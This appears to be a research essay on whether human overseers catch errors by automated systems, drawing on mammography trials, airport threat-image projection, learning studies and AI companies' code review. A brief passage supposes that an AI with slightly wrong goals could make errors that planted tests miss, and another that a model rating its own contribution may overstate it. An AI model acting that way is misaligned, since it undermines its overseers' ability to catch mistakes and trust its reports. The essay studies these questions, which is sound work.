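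The evidence that AI screening reduces interval cancers is weaker. The true rate with AI could plausibly be from 35% lower to 18% higher than without it. The researchers had decided in advance to accept anything up to 20% higher, so the trial shows that AI screening is probably not much worse on this measure, and perhaps better. The trial covered one national programme and one AI system, and did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Enrolment lasted less than two years, and the radiologists had learned to read mammograms without AI, so Bainbridge's warning about later generations applies here too.

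### When the AI gets worse

MASAI tested the AI as it performed at the time. If a hospital replaces its X-ray machines or installs a software update, the AI might make more mistakes, and the outcome would then depend on how many of them the radiologists catch. Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook such a change. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases representing its own patients.

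According to Sánchez, hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warned of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against more than 38,000 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge the program's overall record.

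Some hospitals could also keep the radiologist's judgement independent of the AI. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, the radiologists did not see the AI's results while reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that an examination the AI rated as risky enough went to a joint discussion even when no radiologist had picked it. The AI could then add cancers to the list without leading a radiologist to dismiss one. Pesapane similarly advises radiologists to reach their own reading before opening the AI's. Hiding the AI's results at first may not be enough, though, since Du-Crow's volunteers searched less carefully simply because they knew help was coming.

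Without a trial or deliberately inserted errors, a hospital learns which cancers it missed mainly when women are later diagnosed, which can take up to two years. A clinic that screens 10,000 women would expect only about 17 interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), so a 25% increase could be attributed to chance as easily as the fall in any one Polish doctor's detection rate.

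## Airport screeners and planted threats

Taib's readers missed cancers that they had the skill to find, and airport baggage screeners face a harder version of the same problem. They look at an X-ray image of each bag for a few seconds, and almost no bag contains a bomb or a gun. A screener who knows exactly what a bomb looks like can still miss one because the last hundred thousand bags contained no weapons. Airports respond by planting pictures of weapons among the real bags, which also lets them estimate how many threats their screeners catch.

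### Why people miss rare things

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered images made of overlapping, half-transparent photographs. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and decided much faster that an image had no tool. They had lost attention rather than skill, since they would not have forgotten what tools look like during the experiment.

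Wolfe and his co-authors thought that people who keep correctly answering "nothing here" give up each search a little sooner. They may also become more reluctant to raise an alarm. Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that when targets are rare, people usually find a smaller share of them and also raise fewer false alarms. Taib's readers similarly recalled fewer women, both with and without cancer.

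A third possibility is that people see the target but have already pressed the wrong key out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* with 20 young adults, who each searched 1,400 times for a tool among everyday objects. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Images with a tool | Tools missed, no correction | Tools missed, correction allowed |
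|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

With the correction key, rarity no longer made a significant difference. Airports could offer a similar option by letting screeners call a bag back. However, when other researchers tested such an option in three experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people still missed a larger share of targets when they were rare.

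Speed probably matters too. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers averaged less than three seconds per image, and screeners take three to five. Radiologists often spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study in which rarity had no significant effect on accuracy. People who check AI output by skimming it work at a pace closer to the screeners' than to the radiologists'.

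Professional training does not remove the effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that new American screeners also missed rare targets. According to Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners examined five sets of images, and only the fourth contained many banned objects. They did better on that set and kept some of the gain in the fifth, when banned objects were rare again. Some of that lasting gain could come from practice.

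Common targets of one kind do not keep people alert to rare targets of another. In a second experiment, the 2005 team mixed targets that appeared at different rates, and volunteers missed 11% of the common ones, 25% of the rarer ones and 52% of the rarest. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a similar pattern among players of a phone game about airport screening, who spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

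### What happens when the machine gets better

The screeners and volunteers searched by themselves, whereas Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied people supervising a machine. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for faults, and they had to notice any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose system switched.

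Some of the constant systems were unreliable, so the experiment is better evidence about the effects of constant reliability than of high reliability. The participants also had other tasks to do. When they only had to watch for faults, they noticed the system's failures very well, whether its reliability was constant or not. Many people who oversee AI have other work to do at the same time, so this kind of complacency could well affect them. Experience may not protect them. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, cites simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors in about 55% of the cases where they had the information to catch the machine's mistake.

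The two lines of research suggest that people can become less watchful when a system improves, because it makes fewer errors and behaves more predictably. But that does not necessarily mean that more errors escape. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, and its reviewers miss errors at the rates Fleck and Mitroff measured without correction. If 10% of the outputs are wrong, reviewers miss 19% of the 1,000 errors, and 190 escape. If only 2% are wrong, reviewers miss 31% of the 200 errors, and 62 escape. For escaped errors to increase, the catch rate has to fall much more steeply, as it did in the invented log of caught errors at the start.

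The higher miss rate becomes dangerous if the system gets worse again, perhaps after a faulty update. If errors return to 10% and the reviewers still miss 31% of them, 310 errors get through instead of 190. The reviewers might become more alert, as the new screeners did, but only if they realise that errors have become common.

### Planting threats in real bags

Threat image projection is software that inserts a stored X-ray picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues say in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that airports typically do this to 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it planted the item. If it did, the picture disappears and the screener inspects the bag again. If it did not, staff search the bag. The software also alerts a screener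 who has missed a planted threat, and it records every hit and miss.

Airports use the software to show screeners threats more often, so that they keep looking, and to measure how many each screener catches. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores. The EU also limits X-ray inspection to 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how performance changes over that period.

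The evidence that planted threats make screeners better at finding real ones is thin. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe and others tried in the laboratory, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection of rare targets, and they raised false alarms too. An airport that plants a threat in 3% of bags shows screeners targets much less often than those bursts did. At a similar frequency, Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers still missed nearly a third of the tools. They received no feedback, but the volunteers in the 2005 experiment did, and they missed just as large a share when tools appeared in 1% of images.

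At the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners caught a growing share of planted threats over four years. They may have become more skilled, but they may also have come to recognise the pictures, since the airport had to replace only about a tenth of them each year. The researchers could not separate these explanations. A convincing test would have testers try to smuggle real weapons past screeners who see planted threats and past similar screeners who do not.

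### Covert tests

Airports run covert tests in which an auditor hides a real prohibited item and goes through security like any other passenger. Buser and colleagues compared about 1,200 covert tests of cabin-bag X-ray screening with 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners between July 2015 and June 2019.

Screeners who caught more planted threats were also more likely to pass a covert test. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on planted threats (a typical gap between colleagues) had nearly 50% higher odds of passing. Earlier evidence showed a modest link in one set of data and none in another, so this much larger study is the best reason to think that the scores measure a real ability to spot threats.

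The scores overstate screeners' performance, though. Screeners found the hidden item in 79% of covert tests, whereas they caught about 90% of planted threats in the last 18 months of the study. One reason is that some planted threats look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 600 images from an airport's system to 83 of its screeners. In about one image in six, the planted item lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray, and screeners found those items more easily. But the researchers estimated that without these images, the share of planted threats that screeners missed would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%, so most of the gap between planted threats and covert tests must have other causes. Auditors may hide things better than software that places an image at a random spot.

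Screeners' pass rates on covert tests also depend on how hard the auditors make the tests. In the hardest tests at this airport, the odds of finding the item were about an eighth of those in the easiest. This is one reason to be careful with the most famous result of this kind. Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* reports that in an internal test by the US Department of Homeland Security in 2015, the Transportation Security Administration failed to stop 95% of dangerous items. That figure covers the whole checkpoint, including body searches and manual bag searches, whereas the European figure covers X-ray inspection alone.

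Airports that plant threats still need covert tests. When a screener presses the button and the software shows that it planted nothing, the screener may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Planted threats can teach screeners that anything suspicious is probably a drill. Covert tests correct that expectation by occasionally putting a real weapon in a real bag.

Without these tests, hardly anyone would learn that a screener had stopped paying attention. Most real misses are never discovered, because a passenger who forgot a knife in a backpack usually lands without incident and tells nobody. A planted threat reveals a miss within seconds, and a covert test reveals one as soon as the auditors discuss it with the screeners.

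Some newer scanners use computed tomography to build a three-dimensional image, and they are better at detecting explosives automatically. The machines in Buser's study had no automatic detection of explosives, so its figures describe people searching alone. Screeners who expect the machine to find bombs might search less carefully for them, as Du-Crow's volunteers did when they expected help. An airport could detect this effect only by planting threats that the machine leaves unmarked, as Taib did with the missed cancers.

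### Estimating how many errors escaped

The same method could help an organisation that knows only how many AI errors its reviewers caught. Suppose that its reviewers caught 60 real errors last year, and that it had also planted 100 errors, of which they caught 40. If they catch real errors at the same rate, 60 is 40% of the total:

60 ÷ 0.40 = 150 real errors, of which 90 escaped.

The manager in the invented example could not do this calculation with the log alone. The result is only an estimate, because reviewers with a true rate between about 30% and 50% could easily make 40 catches out of 100. The real total could therefore be between 120 and 200.

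The larger risk is that planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. If reviewers catch 60 real errors and 40% of planted ones, they would seem to have missed 90 real errors. But if they catch only 20% of real errors, they have missed 240. Even a modest difference matters when the catch rate is high. Reviewers who caught 90 real errors and 90% of planted ones would seem to have missed 10. If they caught real errors at the 79% rate that screeners achieved in covert tests, they would have missed about 24.

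Even when each planted error is realistic, the test can also misjudge how many real errors reviewers catch if it has the wrong mix of easy and hard errors. For example, if reviewers catch 80% of easy errors and 20% of hard ones, a test with a larger share of easy errors than real work has will overestimate their catch rate.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 50 | 100 | 150 |
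| Real errors caught | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Planted errors | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Planted errors caught | 40 | 10 | 50 |

Reviewers caught half of the planted errors, so the organisation would estimate 120 real errors (60 ÷ 0.5) when there were 150. If it calculates each kind separately, it correctly estimates 50 easy errors (40 ÷ 0.8) and 100 hard ones (20 ÷ 0.2). *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* makes the related recommendation that airports keep a large library of planted items that represents the threats screeners have to find.

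Planted errors can only be of kinds that someone has thought of, a limit Bainbridge also saw in simulators. An AI system with slightly wrong goals might make errors that nobody has thought of, so reviewers could do well on the planted errors and still miss the ones that matter. Reviewers who know that some errors are tests may also look harder than they otherwise would. This helps while the planting continues, but the organisation can't assume the same catch rate after it stops.

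Judging one person's performance takes many planted errors. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted threats per screener were enough for a rough comparison, as long as the images were not too easy, but that decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, required an average of 214. Screeners saw enough bags to encounter an average of 345 planted threats every six months. A reviewer who checks 20 AI-written reports a day, with errors planted in 3% of them, would need about eight months of working days to reach even 100. An office would probably have to pool its reviewers' results, which would show how well the team checks but would not identify a reviewer who has stopped looking for errors.

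Planting errors in documents is also harder to do safely. A screener who misses a planted gun puts nobody in danger, because the gun exists only on the screen. But an error planted in a contract or a medical report is dangerous if the reviewer approves it, so the organisation would need a reliable way to remove it before the document goes out.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act calls for competent, trained people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, they must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The article does not require anyone to measure how many of the system's errors the overseers notice. The closest it comes to a concrete check is a rule for certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, which requires two competent people to separately confirm a match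 before anyone acts on it.

The EU therefore asks for a score from people who screen luggage, but not from people who check an AI system's decisions about jobs or loans. The rules for high-risk AI do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

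The World Economic Forum piece argues that rules should require overseers to show that they can override the system, not just be present. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that this is difficult to put into law because the legal criteria are hard to turn into tests, and standard evaluation methods may not capture how people, software and organisations work together.

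Airports can test whether screeners detect threats because they know which bags contain a planted gun. A bank could similarly test the staff who review an AI's loan recommendations by adding fictitious applications with plainly wrong recommendations. It would be much harder to test whether an overseer notices that a hiring system is unfair, because competent people may disagree about which recommendations are unfair.

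Noticing errors is also only one part of oversight. Gaube and colleagues add that overseers need the authority to intervene, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting AI output quickly. A planted error would test whether a reviewer notices a wrong recommendation, but it might not show whether she would reject a real one when her manager is counting the files she clears.

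## Students and programmers who learn with AI help

The pilots and radiologists learned their work before they relied on machines. Amy, one of the Finnish accountants, never learned to work out depreciation by hand because the software did it for her. Students and new programmers are now in a similar position, since AI will answer almost any exercise for them. Some of them will later have to check AI work in the same field.

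Researchers can test for never-skilling fairly cleanly by teaching the same material to two randomly assigned groups, letting only one use AI, and then testing both without it.

### Maths lessons in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes in autumn 2023. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published it in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

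The pupils had four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils did practice exercises, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the exercises. Both the practice and the exam counted towards the pupils' grades.

The researchers gave each class one of three kinds of help during the practice. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others also had a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, which behaved much like ChatGPT. The rest had a tutor built on the same model and instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. Teachers had also given the tutor a correct solution to each exercise and a list of pupils' common mistakes.

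| Help during practice | Practice mark | Exam mark, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot as well | 42% | 27% |
| Hint-giving tutor as well | 65% | 32% |

The chatbot raised practice marks by about half and lowered exam marks by 17%, or 5 percentage points, though the true fall could plausibly be from 1 to 10 points. The tutor more than doubled practice marks, but pupils who used it did no better in the exam than pupils who had only a textbook.

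Bastani and colleagues found little sign that the chatbot had harmed pupils by teaching them wrong methods. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a paper about doctors, uses the term "mis-skilling" for learning something wrong from faulty AI output. When the researchers asked the chatbot "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 exercises, it was right only 51% of the time. But pupils did not lose significantly more marks on exam problems when the chatbot had tended to reason wrongly about the matching exercise. The researchers concluded that pupils had mainly used the chatbot as a crutch. They also report that pupils with the chatbot tended to copy its answers, whereas those with the tutor asked for help or tried out answers of their own.

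Pupils did accept the chatbot's wrong answers during practice, though. The researchers' statistical model estimates that chatbot users scored about 36 points higher than pupils with only a textbook on exercises the chatbot always solved correctly, but about 9 points lower on exercises where its reasoning was always wrong. A teacher had just explained the topic and the pupils had their textbooks, yet many evidently handed in worse answers than they would have given without the chatbot. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment made the same kind of mistake, but these pupils had hardly begun to learn what they needed to know to catch the errors.

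Both AI tools also narrowed the gap between strong and weak pupils during practice, but not in the exam. A teacher who marked only the practice work would therefore think the weakest pupils were catching up.

### Fifty-two programmers and an unfamiliar library

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, sponsored a similar trial with professional programmers. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had used Python for over a year but had never used Trio. Trio is a library of ready-made code for writing programs that do other work while waiting for something, such as a file to arrive.

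The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that counted the seconds while other parts of the program ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone could read instructions and search the web. Half also had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI. The researchers had told them that the quiz was coming, but had also told them to work as fast as they could.

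The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, but it is large either way. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be chance, although four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task.

Never-skilling could affect experienced people too, because they are beginners whenever they meet something new. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* makes a related point about doctors, who can have long general experience and still know little about a particular patient's illness.

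Anthropic had earlier estimated that AI can speed up some tasks by 80%. It points out that AI could speed up work people already know how to do and also slow their learning of new work. Most jobs involve both kinds of work.

### Why diagnosing errors matters most

The quiz tested whether people understood the ideas behind Trio, could read Trio code, and could debug it (find what was wrong and why). The gap between the groups was largest on debugging and smallest on reading.

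A common mistake with Trio shows the difference between the two skills. Suppose a program should wait two seconds and then print a greeting. The instruction to wait needs the word "await" in front of it. Without that word, Python prepares the wait but never carries it out, and the greeting appears at once. A reader can easily tell from the code that the program is supposed to wait, but only someone who understands how Trio runs its jobs can see that it won't.

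People who supervise an AI system that writes code need to notice when the code doesn't do what it is meant to do, and understand the cause well enough to judge whether the AI's proposed repair will fix it. They no longer have to remember how to spell each command, since the AI does that. But wrong code from an AI system usually looks like right code, so being able to follow what it is meant to do gives them little protection.

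Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI became better at debugging because they had more to debug. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Many of the extra errors involved the ideas on the quiz, including the missing "await", and people without AI had to solve them on their own. The AI made the tasks easier by removing the errors that would have taught its users the most. A more reliable assistant would remove more of them, so Bainbridge's irony applies to people trying to gain a skill as well as to people losing one.

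*Impact of Generative AI-assisted programming*, a study of high school programming lessons, offers weak support for the idea that relying on AI makes people worse at noticing its errors. Pupils who learned with AI improved more than those taught traditionally at designing algorithms and breaking problems into parts. On "pattern recognition and evaluation", which is closer to checking, only the traditionally taught pupils improved. After the researchers corrected for testing several skills at once, the difference between the groups on that skill could have been due to chance.

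The debugging result needs some caution because Shen and Tamkin had not planned the comparison by question type, and with 26 people in each group the differences between types are imprecise. People taking the quiz were also told to look for a mistake, whereas a code reviewer doesn't know whether there is one. Shen and Tamkin did not test whether people who had learned with AI would miss more errors in AI-written code. Someone could find out by training two groups as they did and then having both review AI-written code containing planted errors, much as airports test screeners with planted weapons.

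### Giving up sooner

Checking also takes persistence, because a reviewer who gives up on a difficult passage approves it without reading it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI assistance affects persistence in three online experiments with 1,222 American adults.

In the first, people worked on 15 fraction problems. Half of them had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5 for the first 12. The assistant already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers then took the assistant away without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right.

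The comparison in that first experiment was unfair. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could meet that threshold without understanding fractions. They removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, so the group without AI lost its weakest members. For the second experiment, they excluded people using a short test that everyone took before the AI was available. They also gave the comparison group a side panel of worked examples, which disappeared when the assistant did. The third experiment used reading-comprehension questions instead of fractions.

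| Final three problems | People | Solved, no AI earlier | Solved, AI earlier | Skipped, no AI earlier | Skipped, AI earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading | 168 | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The second experiment gives the best estimate for fractions, a fall of 6 points rather than 17. The difference in how many questions people skipped in that experiment could be due to chance. In the reading experiment, people who had used AI skipped significantly more questions.

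Liu and colleagues offer two explanations but tested neither directly. AI may change how long people think a problem should take, so that ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. People who never struggle with a problem on their own may also fail to find out what they can do.

These adults had presumably learned fractions at school, so the experiments do not show never-skilling in the strict sense. Much of the gap may come from practice, because the comparison group had just worked through a dozen problems by hand and the AI group had not. With flat pay and no penalty, skipping a tedious sum was also a reasonable choice, and people might persist longer at work that mattered to them. Still, ten minutes with an assistant was enough to produce a measurable difference.

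### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

The averages don't show the large differences in how people used the AI. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the programmers in the AI group and sorted the programmers by what they asked the AI for.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
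| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors, again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write the code, then asked how it worked | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked for explanations or wrote the code themselves scored about as well as the group without AI, or better. People who repeatedly sent their errors to the assistant scored lowest and were also the slowest. Typing out the AI's code by hand took longer than pasting it but made no noticeable difference to the score. Trying to understand the code seems to have helped, and two people did this even though the AI had written all of it.

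Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their second experiment, where 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers and 27% said they had asked for hints or clarification. On the final problems, those who had asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, close to the comparison group's 77%.

People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so these results don't establish that asking for hints protects learning. The remaining 12% of Liu's AI group said they had not used the assistant at all, and they solved 89% of the problems, far more than the comparison group, which had no assistant. They probably did better because keener or more able people were more likely to avoid using the AI. The test at the start showed no significant difference between the groups, but it had only three easy problems. The same doubt applies to Shen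 and Tamkin's programmers, who were compared in groups of two to seven. Those who asked how the code worked might have learned more than the others under any conditions.

The Turkish trial is better evidence because it randomly assigned classes to the hint-giving tutor. The tutor seems to have prevented nearly all of the harm. It also had correct solutions that the chatbot lacked, so the trial cannot fully separate the benefit of hints from the benefit of accuracy. However, the chatbot's mistakes explained little of the fall in exam marks, so the tutor probably prevented harm because it did not hand over answers.

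AI help can also improve learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 experiment with 274 people, those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17% on mathematics problems, compared with less than 2% for those who received no help. The gains from help written by human tutors were not significantly different. The AI tutor in the Turkish experiment produced no gain in the exam, perhaps because its pupils were compared with classmates who had a lesson, notes and a textbook. AI help seems much better than no help, but the evidence that it is better than ordinary teaching is weaker.

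A tutor that withholds answers protects learners only if they don't turn to other AI tools. In the Turkish classrooms, a teacher and another member of staff made sure pupils did not open other programs. Shen and Tamkin had no such supervision in their early trial runs, and about 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. After a firmer warning, about 25% still did. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment service and check screen recordings before they could trust the comparison.

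AI companies now offer optional settings for learners, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode, but students can easily turn them off. Liu and colleagues call such measures "band-aids" and want developers to build systems that give weight to what people will be able to do later. They don't show how to train such a system. A company that built one would also lose some impatient users to competitors that just give the answer.

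### Whether learners can tell

Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, argue that people who use an AI assistant get no warning that they have stopped practising a skill, because they still do the task and stop practising only the judgement that the assistant now supplies. The same was true of the editor who approved the mistranslated contract.

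The argument about learners relies on illusions of understanding that the researchers Messeri and Crockett described. People may overestimate how deeply they can explain something, believe they have considered every possibility when they have seen only those the AI offered, or assume the AI is objective. Any of these illusions could make learners feel finished too soon.

In 2024, Macnamara and colleagues knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills. They had no new data and reasoned from studies of older automation, including Casner's study of pilots. They allowed that the loss of skill may not matter for long in fields where AI becomes nearly perfect, but they doubted that medicine would be one of them.

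The Turkish trial provides the best direct evidence that learners can be unaware of AI's effect on their learning. In surveys at the end of each session, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had done worse in the exam or learned less, although they had done worse. Those who had used the hint-giving tutor thought it had significantly improved their exam performance, but they did about as well as they would have without it. High-achieving pupils were overoptimistic too, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the university where several of the researchers work.

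An easy practice session may explain both mistakes. A pupil who has just scored 65% on the exercises has good reason to think she understands the topic. She also cannot know how she would have done without the AI, so she is unlikely to notice a loss of five points on an exam where the average mark is 32%.

Shen and Tamkin's programmers were less mistaken about how much they had learned. On a scale from one to seven, the AI group rated their own learning lower than the group without AI did. Some wrote afterwards that they had felt "lazy" or still had many gaps in their understanding, and several wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked. Their responses are an exception to Macnamara's argument, and they come from the trial with the largest loss of learning.

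Two things may explain the difference. The programmers were adults who had taught themselves new tools before and knew what learning one feels like. They also rated their learning after a quiz that tested ideas they had skipped, but the exam in Turkey repeated the types of problem that pupils had just seen the chatbot solve, so it may have felt familiar. If the quiz made the programmers aware of their gaps, they would have been less aware of them in an ordinary job, where the task ends when the program runs.

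For learners, knowing that they have learned little is also less useful than knowing what they have missed. A programmer may readily admit to being hazy about Trio and still not know to look for a missing "await", which was Amy's problem too. Such learners can approve bad work even when they are modest about what they know.

Liu's second explanation suggests that people who always turn to AI might also underestimate what they can do and give up on problems they could solve. Nobody asked the people in those experiments to predict their own scores, so this remains a guess. If it is right, an overseer might trust her own judgement too much on familiar-looking work and too little when she disagrees with the AI.

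### How long the gap lasts

All three experiments were short. The Turkish pupils used AI for part of four lessons, Shen and Tamkin's programmers for about half an hour, and Liu's adults for around ten minutes. The researchers tested people immediately afterwards, so the results don't show whether the gap would have closed later, for example when a programmer had to use Trio again and looked up what she had missed, or widened as later lessons built on the earlier ones.

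There is little evidence on longer periods, and it is mixed. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed a lasting disadvantage. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit. Under supervision, undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, some with AI and some without. Those with AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on later tests without it, and the gain was still there after a week. That gain is slightly larger than the loss in the Turkish trial, about 0.2 standard deviations.

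The results may differ because the AI took over different tasks. Contractor and Reyes found that students with AI spent less time writing and more time looking for information, and they tested the students' knowledge of the topic. In the other experiments, the AI did the task that researchers later tested. If this explains the difference, AI weakens the skill it replaces and can strengthen others by freeing up time. That would help little with oversight, because people often hand over the skill they will need for checking the AI's work. The students in Contractor and Reyes's study also wrote better essays with AI, but this does not show that they had become better writers.

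*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), a preprint about writing essays with an AI assistant, warns of an accumulating "cognitive debt". But Liu and colleagues count it, along with Shen and Tamkin's study, among those limited by small samples, so it adds little evidence of a lasting effect.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is slow to arrive. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only in small groups and over short periods. AI companies have usage records for huge numbers of people, but those records show what users produced, not what they learned. The paper therefore does not claim that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026, raises this concern about ordinary schoolwork, but FutureEd notes that it has not yet been peer reviewed.

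Testing learners without AI is useful even if they will always have it, because some may have to check its work. Kevin Crowston, who studies how programmers learn, told Lenharo that people using AI perform well because they are "basically borrowing skills". That is enough for someone who needs only a working program. But a person hired to check the AI needs skills of her own, because relying on the same system would remove the independence that makes her check useful.

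In the experiments, the researchers could see the gap within the hour because they took the AI away and had a comparison group that had never used it. Schools also take the AI away for closed-book exams, but if every class has been using it, there is no comparison group, and a five-point fall across a year group could equally mean that the exam was harder. Most employers don't hold exams, so a programmer who let an assistant write her first Trio code will probably find out how well she can debug it when the program fails.

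## Engineers and AI companies reviewing work done by AI

In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who used AI fell furthest behind the others on debugging, a skill people need when they review code written by AI. Engineers at AI companies now type less code than they direct AI to write and then review, and some of that code is used to build the next AI system. If they miss an error, it could end up in the system they later use to write and check code.

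Software teams keep good records of their checking. A programmer who wants to change shared code usually opens a pull request, which shows colleagues the lines that would change. A colleague reads it, perhaps comments, and approves it, and the change is then merged. If the change causes trouble, somebody can undo it with a revert. Researchers can count the pull requests, comments, approvals, merges and reverts, but the counts don't show how carefully anyone read the code.

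### How much of the work AI does

Most figures on AI's share of the work come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic considers this figure conservative, because it misses some of Claude's lines and the remaining lines include code generated by other software. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputed an earlier version of that claim.

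The share of code written by AI doesn't show who made the important decisions. Anthropic says that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added a figure for research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale used, which runs from no AI involvement to AI working with no human involvement. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic puts 26% of its AI research and development at that level in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at the highest level.

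Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the index will be too high. If Claude also drafts some of the records, part of the rise could come from a change in who writes up the work.

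OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead measures how long agents run. It reports that in mid-August the company's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, whereas before June agents had worked less in total than people. The company says it now has an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Running time shows how much work people hand over but not how much of it succeeds, because an agent can run for hours and produce nothing useful.

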